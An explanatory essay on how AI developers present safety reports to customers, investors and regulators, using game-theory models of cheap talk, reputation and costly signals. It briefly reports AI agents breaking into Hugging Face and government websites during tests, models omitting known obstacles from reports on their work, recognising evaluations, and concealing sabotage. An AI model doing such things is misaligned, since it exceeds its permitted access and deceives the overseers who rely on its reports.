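# How AI developers use safety reports strategically, and how investors and regulators respond

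## What AI safety reports are and who reads them

In an AI safety report, a developer tells outsiders what dangers its AI models pose and how it manages them. OpenAI (the maker of the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Meta (Muse) all publish these reports. The dangers range from models giving harmful advice in a chat to models helping someone build a biological weapon, helping someone break into computer systems, or acting against the wishes of the people who run them. Customers, investors, regulators and rival developers all read these reports, and the developer gains or loses from what each group decides.

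### Five kinds of report

The best-known kind of safety report is the system card, which a developer publishes with a particular model. Anthropic's web page on its voluntary commitments describes a card for each new model family, with test results, known limitations and some account of the training. A minor release may get only a supplement, such as OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. Government institutes and nonprofits test some models before release, but according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, companies still do much of the testing themselves. Developers also correct mistakes in published cards. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic fixed several figures that carried the wrong model's name.

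A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. The developer writes its own framework and can rewrite it at any time. Few customers will read one, but the thresholds in a system card are hard to understand without it.

Periodic risk reports are newer. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, assessing the overall risk from its systems and giving its reasons for continuing to develop and deploy them. Each report goes to the company's board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake and elect part of the board. Outside reviewers also examine it. Because these reports come out on a schedule, they can include bad news that arrives between launches. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos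 5.1, Anthropic referred readers to the August 2026 Risk Report for its "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

A developer does not control the date of an incident report and does not always control who writes it. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack first. OpenAI followed with a technical report in August, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its own investigation. Regulators and security teams are the natural readers of these reports because they want to know whether such an attack could happen again. Four months after the attack, OpenAI told these readers in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had cut its training systems off from the internet.

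The last kind comes from securities law. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement, Form S-1, that lists risk factors, meaning whatever could hurt the investment. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews the statement before the sale. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft in June 2026 and filed publicly on October 26. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in the filing by SpaceX, the rocket and AI company. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

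In its IPO filing, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but it frames them as risks to shareholders because those are what the law requires it to disclose. It describes even a serious accident at another developer as something that "could adversely affect our business". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second prospectus.

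### Inside one system card

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares eight release documents, from OpenAI's GPT-4 card to Meta's report on Muse Spark. Samadi considers a document good if an outsider can follow each step: what the developer measured, which threshold the measurement relates to, which safeguards apply, what risk remains and why the developer released the model anyway. In Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, an outsider can follow some of these steps but not all.

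In one biology capability test, for example, participants worked with the model on a problem about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of 16 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' submissions unaided would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the verdict but complained that readers cannot tell what higher number would have reversed it. This is a serious break at the second step of Samadi's chain, because without a number the developer can decide whether the model has reached the threshold after seeing the result.

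One card covers both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 because they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos has looser restrictions, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A reader who wants to know how dangerous Fable is therefore needs evidence about the restrictions as well as the model. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warned its investors that users may circumvent the safeguards or the company may disable them by accident.

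Days before the card appeared, METR, an outside tester, estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. Anthropic nonetheless judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for accelerating AI research, which thezvi considered the card's worst failing. METR's estimate does not settle the dispute because it refers to a different internal model, though thezvi considers the two close in ability. Without METR's report, however, outsiders would have had only Anthropic's assessment to rely on.

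Some of what developers publish reflects badly on them. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on November 17, 2026, placed both new models, Astra and Sol, at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It also placed Astra at "High" for AI self-improvement, a first for a model OpenAI had released. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes several less flattering findings. The models resisted jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its restrictions) less well than before, so OpenAI adjusted which requests they refuse. They were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

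The developer decides whether to release a model. OpenAI requires one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The process can end with OpenAI holding a model back, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that some kinds of misbehaviour had increased, including skill at concealing sabotage. It judged that none of this affected the release decision and deployed the model. It told investors that such decisions were judgement calls and that it could not guarantee getting them right.

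### What each reader has to decide

Customers decide whether to use a model, and for what. GPT-6.2 Astra omits obstacles when it reports on its work. This matters little to a tourist asking for restaurant tips, but a good deal to a firm that lets the model write software unattended, because it determines how much checking the firm's staff must do.

Investors decide whether to buy, hold or sell, and at what price, so a danger matters to them when it affects revenue or costs, or leads to litigation. Partnership on AI's *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI* lists what they look for, including who in the company oversees the risks and how its approach compares with that of competitors. The organisation treats system cards and incident reports as tools for other audiences. Investors can still learn from them, but have to work out for themselves how, for example,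 a biology test result might affect next year's sales.

Regulators decide whether to investigate a developer, restrict a model or write a new rule. They are responsible for people who neither bought the product nor own shares in the developer, so they most need to know about harms that customers and shareholders can ignore.

### From voluntary habit to partial duty

OpenAI published the GPT-4 system card in March 2023, though no law required it to. The system card developed from the model card, a short data sheet that Mitchell and colleagues had proposed for any trained model. OpenAI used the longer format to explain why it was releasing a system with known faults. Samadi notes that the company conceded its safeguards were limited and in some cases brittle.

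In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to test models before release and report publicly on their capabilities and limits. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish similar frameworks, define the risks they would consider intolerable, and hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below that threshold.

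A voluntary framework is weak because the company that wrote it can change it. In 2023 Anthropic committed to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the definition was missing. A spokesperson answered that the 2023 text was outdated, and the company later added that its current policy set capability thresholds for ASL-4. That policy did not include the detailed warning-sign tests promised in 2023.

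In August 2025, Anthropic's commitments page listed one safety framework, the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, and no risk reports. By July 2026, it listed risk reports and a second framework. Anthropic had published that framework in December 2025 to comply with SB 53, California's law on developers of the most capable models, and with other regulation. The company still describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and says that it sometimes goes further than the law. A reader in 2026 therefore finds some documents that the developer must publish and others that it chooses to publish, often on the same subject.

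### Reports as evidence

A developer knows more about its model than any reader does, including which tests it ran but left out of its report and how hard its staff tried to draw out dangerous behaviour. Samadi reports that OpenAI, in the system card for its o1 model, cautioned that its results were a lower bound on the risk, since further prompting or training might reveal more.

How far should a good result move someone who lacks this knowledge? Bayes' rule gives the answer for a rational reader. Call the probability that the reader assigns to a claim before seeing the report the prior, and the probability afterwards the posterior. Suppose the prior that a model is safe is 60%, and suppose the developer's test passes every safe model but also 20% of unsafe ones. Out of 100 such models, 60 are safe and all of them pass. Of the 40 unsafe models, 8 pass. A pass therefore comes from a safe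 model in 60 cases out of 68:

P(safe | pass) = (0.6 × 1) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.6 / 0.68 ≈ 0.88

The posterior is about 88%. A failed test would have brought it down to zero, since no safe model fails.

The posterior depends on the 20% pass rate for unsafe models, which a reader usually cannot check. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had. If unsafe models can tell a test from real use and behave differently in each, more of them will pass. If their pass rate rises from 20% to 50%, the posterior falls to 60 out of 80, or 75%. If every unsafe model passes, the posterior is 60%, the same as the prior, so the test was worthless.

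It also matters who else has seen the evidence. A system card is a public signal, which every reader sees and knows that the others see too. A customer's own trial of the model is a private signal, which only that customer sees. Suppose three customers each run a separate test of the kind above, with independent errors. An unsafe model passes all three tests with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If all three customers rely instead on the one test in the developer's card, there is a 20% chance that they all wrongly accept an unsafe model.

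This arithmetic doesn't account for the author's interests, and readers disagree about how to do so. Anthropic, for example, had shares to sell when it filed its S-1. Mills called the risk factors in it the wildest in the history of such filings, while the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the same pages that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" in order to look like a normal business. In the example above, someone who ignores the report stays at 60% and someone who takes it at face value moves to 88%. To choose between them, a reader has to judge what the developer stood to gain from a pass and what it would have published had the model failed.

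## Why a developer may understate or overstate risk

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) expected a reputation for safety to help a developer attract customers and skilled staff. They added that safer development lowers the chance of a large accident that would ruin the developer's reputation. Staff are a demanding audience because they can compare a report with what they see at work. In September 2026 the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon resigned in a post on X, calling for a pause in development before "superhuman" systems escaped their makers' control.

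Customers put less pressure on a developer when they use its model through another company's product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of travel agencies that use a chatbot built on a developer's model. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, travellers blame the agency. In Tsoy's model, the agencies bear the whole cost of such accidents. The developer profits from safety only through the fee it can negotiate with them, so it collects only part of the benefit and may invest too little. Competition, however, leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. The model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes, which may harm people who have no contract with anyone in the supply chain.

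Investors and regulators can react to the same sentence in opposite ways, so a developer has reasons both to understate and to overstate risk. Understating a danger protects sales and gives regulators less cause to restrict the model. Overstating it can advertise the product, since a model that can break into well-defended computers is probably also good at writing software. It can also encourage rules that hurt rivals more. Suppose a testing rule costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in revenue, but 40% for one with $50 million. Economists call it regulatory capture when a company shapes regulation to its own advantage.

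### Fear as marketing

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that the most advanced American models were powerful enough to be dangerous, and called for regulation and independent testing before release. The Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) asked what they had to gain. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and the American midterm elections were weeks away.

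Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, argued that by presenting themselves as the safest bet, the leading developers attract investors, chipmakers and technology companies, and with them the capital and computing power that smaller rivals need. He called the result "a wall or a moat", which requires no new law.

Conrad Stosz was more concerned with who would do the checking. He used to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal agency that tests some developers' models, and now works at Transluce, an evaluation lab. He noted that the companies were promising to set their own terms for audits and choose their own evaluators, rather than asking for more oversight from his old agency. A developer that does both can take credit for being open to inspection with little risk of failing an inspection.

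Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of human extinction distracts from existing harms, such as the use of AI in war.

The charge that AI companies use safety warnings strategically is strongest when it allows that the danger may be real. A company can believe its own warnings and still choose the timing, emphasis and remedy that suit it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, fears that AI could help people create biological weapons, yet he thinks the companies' talk of danger serves to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to act. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accuses a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of fearmongering, and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, complains of excessive alarm. Sacks and Kokotajlo disagree about the danger, but both discount what the companies say about it. Huang has a commercial interest too, since a slowdown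 in AI would hurt Nvidia's chip sales.

The developers reply that their record is consistent. An Anthropic spokesperson told Associated Press that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, which would mean it started well before the share sale. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had paused training of its most advanced models, which is a bigger sacrifice than giving a speech. Some of the warnings also rest on events that outsiders have confirmed. Hugging Face itself disclosed the July break-in, and Transluce revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked American and Australian government websites.

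In October 2026, Anthropic's critics and defenders got a more concrete proposal to debate. Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reported that the company had drafted a bill that would let the federal government block the release of a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI system beyond human control. Developers would have to test their models, publish the findings and let independent evaluators review the models routinely.

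The bill is some evidence against the charge of capture, because the power to block releases would cover the most powerful models, some of which Anthropic makes. Compulsory outside review would also partly answer Stosz's complaint, though much depends on who would choose the evaluators. Whether small rivals would suffer depends on which developers have to test and what the testing costs. But the Trump administration had so far rejected calls for more oversight, and a company that proposes a strict law with little chance of passing gets credit for the proposal without facing the restrictions. The bill is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than it would be if Congress were about to vote on it.

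The companies' motives remain uncertain, but a reader can assess a warning without knowing them. A warning is informative if a developer with a harmless model would not have issued it. Economists have studied when that condition holds.

### When talk is cheap

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) calls a claim cheap talk if nobody can verify it, it does not bind the speaker, and making it does not in itself leave the speaker worse off. Such a claim matters only if it changes what listeners believe and then do. In verifiable disclosure, the opposite extreme, the speaker can withhold evidence but cannot lie. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats these as two ends of a range. A test score that outsiders can reproduce is near the verifiable end. A verdict that a model remains below a threshold is nearer the cheap-talk end if the developer never said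 what result would put the model above it. Anthropic's prospectus is somewhere between, because securities law penalises false statements to investors.

Cheap talk can still be informative. In the simplest cases, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes, the speaker can reveal everything if both parties want the same thing, but the listener learns nothing useful if one's gain is always the other's loss. For cases in between, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found in *Strategic Information Transmission* that the speaker divides the possible facts into ranges and reports only which range the truth falls in. On their assumptions, the listener does better as the two parties' preferences grow more alike.

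Suppose a model's true risk lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and only the developer knows the value. The regulator wants the strictness of its restrictions to match the risk, so it would choose a strictness of 60 if it knew the risk was 60. The developer wants restrictions 10 points laxer than that, and it dislikes restrictions that are too lax as much as ones that are too strict by the same amount.

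A regulator cannot rely on developers to report their exact risk. If it believed precise figures, a developer with a risk of 60 would report 50 and get the treatment it wanted. Other developers would also understate their risk, and the regulator would stop believing the figures.

Two vague messages do work. Let "low" mean a risk below 70 and "high" a risk above it. A regulator who hears "low" expects a risk of 35 on average and sets strictness at 35. One who hears "high" sets it at 85. A developer with a risk of 60 wants a strictness of 50, which is closer to 35 than to 85, so it says "low". A developer with a risk of 80 wants 70 and truthfully says "high", because 85 is closer to what it wants than 35. At a risk of exactly 70 the developer wants 60, which is 25 points from either response, so it has no preference. This indifference fixes the boundary. If the developer wants restrictions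 laxer by *b* points, the boundary *c* has to satisfy

c − b = ½ × [c/2 + (c + 100)/2], which gives c = 50 + 2b

If what the two parties want differs by 5 points, three messages are possible, and the regulator learns more than it would at 10 points, where only two are possible. At 25 points, the boundary for "low" reaches 100, so every developer says "low" and the regulator learns nothing from it.

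Vague wording in a system card isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness, because readers who know what the developer wants from them may not believe anything more precise. If a regulator demands more precise figures but has no way to check them, the extra precision will not make the figures more informative.

### Two audiences at once

The example had one reader, but a published safety report has many. Farrell and Gibbons asked how a second audience changes what a speaker can credibly say. In their model, the speaker knows which of two states is true, and each audience chooses between two actions. The speaker can address the audiences separately or together.

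Suppose a developer knows whether its model is dangerous. If investors believe the model is dangerous, they take this as a sign of capability, and the developer gains 5. If regulators believe it, they impose restrictions, and the developer loses 3 if the model really is dangerous and 7 if it is harmless. The loss could be smaller for a dangerous model because the developer would have had to restrict much of it anyway, whereas restrictions on a harmless model prevent sales that would have been safe. The table gives the developer's net gain from saying "dangerous" instead of "harmless" when investors and regulators believe the claim.

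| The model is really | Told to investors alone | Told to regulators alone | Said in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | +5 | −3 | +2 |
| Harmless | +5 | −7 | −2 |

Both developers would say "dangerous" if speaking only to investors and "harmless" if speaking only to regulators, so neither audience would learn anything. In public, the developer with the dangerous model still gains a net 2 by saying "dangerous", but the one with the harmless model would lose 2, so each tells the truth. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. The speaker is tempted to lie to each audience in a different direction, and in public these temptations offset each other.

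The result depends on the difference between 3 and 7. If restrictions cost both developers 3, both gain 2 by saying "dangerous" in public, and the statement is worthless again. For the truth to come out, the investors' reward has to be at least the cost of restrictions to the developer with the dangerous model and at most their cost to the other:

cost if dangerous ≤ investors' reward ≤ cost if harmless

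A reward of 8 would make developers with dangerous and harmless models alike say "dangerous", and a reward of 2 would make both say "harmless". This makes the marketing charge more precise. In the autumn of 2026 the federal government was rejecting new rules, so a public warning brought little immediate risk of federal restrictions, whether or not it was true. If investors were rewarding warnings, as Rolfes believes, a developer with a harmless model also had reason to issue one. State governments could still have imposed costs. The theoretical model shows that making the warnings in public was not enough to make them believable, but it does not show that they were false.

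Investors may also reward the developer less than the example assumes, because they care whether regulators will restrict the product. Farrell and Gibbons assume that each audience cares about the truth and its own choice, but not about what the other audience does. If the prospect of restrictions cuts the investors' reward from 5 to 2, even the developer with the dangerous model says "harmless".

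A developer may also prefer to stay vague even when it could credibly tell the truth. Suppose investors pay the 5 as long as they think there is at least a 30% chance that the model is dangerous, and regulators act only above 60%. If both start at 50%, an uninformative statement brings the developer 5 from investors and no restrictions. The truth would bring it 2 if the model is dangerous and nothing if it is harmless. Farrell and Gibbons give a similar example of a boss with one promotion to give and two candidates, who may keep both from leaving by staying vague.

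Having to report publicly can also lead a developer to lie when it would have told the truth in private. Suppose a developer gains 2 from telling a government tester about a flaw, because the tester helps fix it, and gains 2 from truthfully reporting that there is no flaw. But it loses 5 if customers hear it admit a flaw. In private, it tells the tester about the flaw. In public, admitting the flaw would leave it 3 worse off, so it denies the flaw. The tester learns nothing from the denial, because the developer would say the same thing if there were no flaw. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, and give the example of letters of recommendation, which may be less honest if the writer expects the subject to read them. This is a reason to let evaluators receive some findings in confidence, though the public then has to trust the evaluators.

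With two possible states, a speaker who would be honest with each audience separately will also be honest with both together. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, found that this no longer holds with three types of speaker, because some can communicate in private but have nothing credible to say in public. Battaglini and Makarov found some support for the basic theory in the laboratory games reported in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*. Senders conveyed more information where the theory allowed an honest outcome than where it predicted only meaningless talk. Adding a second audience also changed what senders communicated to the first.

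### Reputation over time

A developer that publishes repeatedly may still mislead readers, even though they can compare its old reports with what happened afterwards. In Joel Sobel's 1985 model, a listener does not know whether an adviser is a friend or an enemy. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) summarises this line of work as showing that the enemy sometimes tells the truth to build trust and sometimes lies to exploit it. A run of accurate system cards on minor matters is therefore weak evidence that a card is accurate when billions of dollars depend on it.

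Sobel assumed that a friendly adviser tells the truth. Morris dropped that assumption and showed that a friendly adviser may lie to avoid looking biased. His opening example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor policy. If she says so, the policy maker may think she is racist and discount her advice on everything else, so she may recommend affirmative action against her own judgement.

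The same can happen to an honest developer whose readers suspect it of hype. Suppose half of all models are dangerous, and an honest developer's tests give the right answer 80% of the time. A regulator thinks the developer is equally likely to be honest or an alarmist, which always says "dangerous" whatever its tests show. The developer's tests point to danger, it says so, and the model does turn out to be dangerous. An honest developer would have given this warning with probability 0.8 and an alarmist with probability 1, so

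P(honest | correct warning) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.44

The developer was right, but its reputation has fallen from 50% to 44%. If it had falsely said "harmless", its reputation would have risen to 100%, because an alarmist never says that.

A developer's reputation then determines how much its next warning counts. A regulator who thinks there is a 50% chance of danger, and is certain that the developer is honest, moves to 80% on hearing "dangerous". If the regulator thinks there is only a 44% chance that the developer is honest, the same warning moves the estimate to about 59%. A developer that expects to have something more important to say next year therefore has a public-spirited reason to suppress a true warning now. Morris proved that if the honest adviser cares enough about later influence, no information gets through in the current round, so alarmists gain nothing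 from raising the alarm.

Readers may instead suspect a developer of always calling its models "harmless" in order to sell them. An honest developer then protects its reputation by sounding more worried than its tests justify. In 2026 developers faced both suspicions. Sacks accused them of spreading fear, while thezvi accused Anthropic of downplaying the danger in its prospectus. An honest developer shades its report in one direction or the other depending on whose opinion it will need later.

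In Morris's model, concern for reputation also restrains biased advisers and helps readers learn which advisers are biased. Either benefit can outweigh the loss of honest warnings, so Morris does not conclude that readers should ignore reputation. The model assumes that the truth comes out after every round, but with AI it often will not, because a safeguard that prevents an attack also removes the proof that the attack was possible. If the truth never emerges in the example above, a warning cuts the developer's reputation to 33%, and nothing later vindicates the developer.

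An expert who has no bias to hide may still want to look competent. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, studied experts whom others judge by comparing their reports with what actually happens. Suppose an expert's test is right 70% of the time, and everyone starts out 80% sure that a model is harmless. The test points to danger. The probability that the model is dangerous is then

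(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 37%

Even after a test result that should raise the estimated probability of danger from 20% to 37%, "harmless" is still more likely to be correct. An expert who wants to turn out right therefore says "harmless", and the reader never learns of the result. With a test of this accuracy, the expert reports truthfully only if the probability of danger before the test lies between 30% and 70%. A more accurate test widens that range.

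Outside evaluators face this pressure as well as developers, because their reputations depend on being right. It favours reassurance before any serious incident, but can favour alarm after a summer of break-ins, when readers expect bad news. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that full honesty breaks down under very general conditions, and that in their main examples experts lean towards what people already expect. However, experts who know how good they are may exaggerate if readers take their stated beliefs at face value. In an earlier paper, *Professional Advice*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (1999) found that such an expert could credibly report the direction of the evidence but not its strength. Readers may therefore believe "more dangerous than the last model" but not "four times more dangerous".

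### The press as a check

In these models, someone eventually finds out the truth and holds the speaker accountable. If governments do not do this, journalists might. After the news site Vox revealed clauses that stopped departing employees from criticising OpenAI, the company removed the clauses. In 2024, Google's search feature suggested putting glue on pizza. Google adjusted the feature after users spread the answer on social media and newspapers reported it.

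In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) tested how far such pressure can go without formal regulation. They used evolutionary game theory, which models how more successful strategies displace less successful ones in a population. Developers in their model make safe or unsafe products. Users adopt everything, adopt nothing, or follow one of two news outlets. One outlet investigates and charges for its work, while the other is free but no more accurate than a coin toss.

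In one modeled setting, a developer earns 0.4 when a user adopts its product, and making the product safe costs an extra 0.2. Suppose all users follow the investigative outlet, which judges developers correctly 90% of the time. A safe developer then earns an average of 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.16 per user, and an unsafe one earns 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. If the outlet is right only 70% of the time, the safe developer earns 0.08 and the unsafe one 0.12. Safety is more profitable only if the outlet's accuracy is above 75%. Good reporting can therefore fail as a check on developers if safety is expensive. It can also fail if users find it too expensive to read.

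Investigative news also becomes a weaker check once every product is safe, because users stop paying for it. A user who pays 0.05 for the investigative outlet then earns 0.31, since the outlet sometimes warns against a good product, while a user who adopts every product without checking earns 0.40. Once users stop checking, an unsafe developer can earn 0.4, compared with 0.2 for a safe one, so unsafe products spread until users find the news worth paying for again. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found such cycles in many of their simulations.

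Other simulations collapsed, with every developer unsafe and every user refusing to adopt. In the setting above, a population that began with half its developers safe went through cycles, while one that began with 45% safe collapsed. With a lower safety cost of 0.1, 38.6% of about 1.17 million starting points led to collapse. When individuals occasionally tried a new strategy at random, simulated populations could recover even from a state with no safe developers.

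The investigative outlet in that model always investigates. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, treated commentators as self-interested too, and added regulators as a fourth population. A commentator gains reputation from a correct recommendation and loses it from a wrong one, but has to pay to investigate. Investigating is worthwhile if

share of users who follow × chance of error without investigating × (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong) > cost of investigating

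Suppose the reward and the penalty are both 1, and a commentator who guesses has a 50% chance of being wrong. An investigation that costs 0.5 is then worthwhile only if more than half of users follow the recommendations. One that costs 5 is never worthwhile, even if every user follows them.

In Balabanova and colleagues' model, when commentators always reported accurately on developers, users learned to trust them and developers built safely, even without effective regulation. When commentators could choose whether to report accurately, and stood to gain little from accuracy or lose little from mistakes, factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased.

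A claim in a system card is much more expensive to check than a pizza recipe. Anyone can see that a recipe shouldn't include glue, but few newsrooms can measure whether a model helps people make weapons. They depend on specialists such as Transluce and METR, which depend on developers for much of their access. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also assume that an unsafe product harms its user, which gives the user a reason to pay for a warning. But a user whose model helps a stranger plan an attack may suffer no harm, and so has little reason to read the investigation or switch to a safer product.

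## When a safety commitment is costly enough to believe

People who cannot check a developer's claims can still learn from its actions, if a less careful developer would not have done the same. The economist Michael Spence worked out this logic in 1973 using the example of education. Employers cannot see how able a job applicant is. But if less able people find studying harder, employers can use degrees to identify able applicants, even if those applicants learned nothing useful while studying. Economists call such an act a costly signal.

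For a safety measure to work as a signal, the reputation it earns has to be worth more than it costs a careful developer and less than it costs a careless one:

cost to a careful developer < gain in reputation < cost to a careless developer

Suppose a developer gains 10 in reputation by holding a model back for extra safety work. The delay has a net cost of 6 for a careful developer and 14 for a careless one. Both lose the same sales, but the careful developer puts more value on the faults its staff find during the delay. Delaying would leave the careful developer 4 better off and the careless one 4 worse off. Only the careful developer delays, so a reader who sees a delay knows that the developer is careful.

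If the careless developer's cost falls to 8, perhaps because it was short of chips and could not have launched on time anyway, it gains 2 by copying the delay. If every careless developer copies the delay, a reader who initially thought half of all developers were careful will still think so after seeing a delay.

Readers give less credit for a delay when they suspect that careless developers are copying careful ones, and this limits how many careless developers delay. Suppose there are four careful developers and four careless ones, and the gain from delaying is 10 times the reader's confidence that a developer who delays is careful. If all four careful developers and one careless one delay, that confidence is 80% and the gain is 8. This only offsets the careless developer's loss from delaying, so no other careless developers join it. A delay still raises the reader's confidence from 50%,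 but to 80% instead of 100%.

The signal depends on the sacrifice costing some developers more than others. If it costs every developer 8, they will all make it, and if it costs every developer 12, none will make it for the sake of reputation alone. Knowing that a sacrifice was large is therefore of little use without knowing which developers would have found it harder.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, describes one way caution earns a reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls asking new recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to mention it to the companies they had turned down. Those companies then tended to take an interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". If the practice spreads, AI may become safer, but the practice no longer distinguishes careful developers from the rest. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing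 the Frontier Essay*, adds that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give rivals a false idea of how much the practice matters to recruits.

### Four ways to pay

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, applied the idea of costly signals to AI. The paper, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, deals largely with governments judging one another's intentions. It defines a costly signal more loosely than Spence does, as any statement or action for which the sender will lose money, political standing or reputation if it backs down. It distinguishes four mechanisms, mainly by when the sender bears the cost.

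A developer ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test its models. The promise is almost no burden to a developer that means to keep it but a heavy one to a developer that does not, and Spence's condition requires this difference.

The sender of a signal pays sunk costs at the start and cannot get them back. CSET gives the example of large investments in testing facilities. A careless developer with enough money can build the same facilities and ignore what the tests find, which weakens the signal.

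Reducible costs also come at the start, but the sender can recover them by behaving well. One example is investing in models whose workings people can interpret. Suppose this costs any developer 14, and a developer that uses it to catch faults early saves 8. The careful developer's net cost is 6 and the careless one's is 14, as in the example above.

Instalment costs fall due over time. For example, a developer that agrees to keep accounting for the chips in its data centres must pay to do so for as long as the arrangement lasts, and outsiders can see if the developer stops.

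The CSET report also compared OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI published a candid system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, and Toner and her co-authors regarded it as a costly signal of concern for safety. But they thought OpenAI had already overshadowed it by releasing ChatGPT four months earlier, which set off a rush among technology companies to launch their own products. Anthropic trained a version of Claude in 2022 and kept it off the market until other companies offered something similar. Toner and her co-authors saw this as a signal of restraint, and its instalment costs were the revenue Anthropic went without. The comparison illustrates the report's general warning that an organisation's signals can contradict one another.

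Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. According to the New York Times, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained to her that the paper criticised OpenAI while praising its rival. She defended it as an academic analysis. Altman told colleagues that any criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. The paper's argument about costly signals supports him, because a director who criticises her own company has something to lose, which gives readers more reason to believe her. Toner later said that Altman misled other directors in an attempt to remove her. In November 2023 the board dismissed him, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, and Toner left the board. The paper was one of several grievances and does not by itself explain the dismissal.

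### A pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. It withdrew that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. The new policy calls for delay while Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors, but the company may continue once it loses that lead.

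Anthropic's reason was that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), makes a similar argument with numbers. If AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic builds it quickly, and a 60% chance when a rival does, then Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone.

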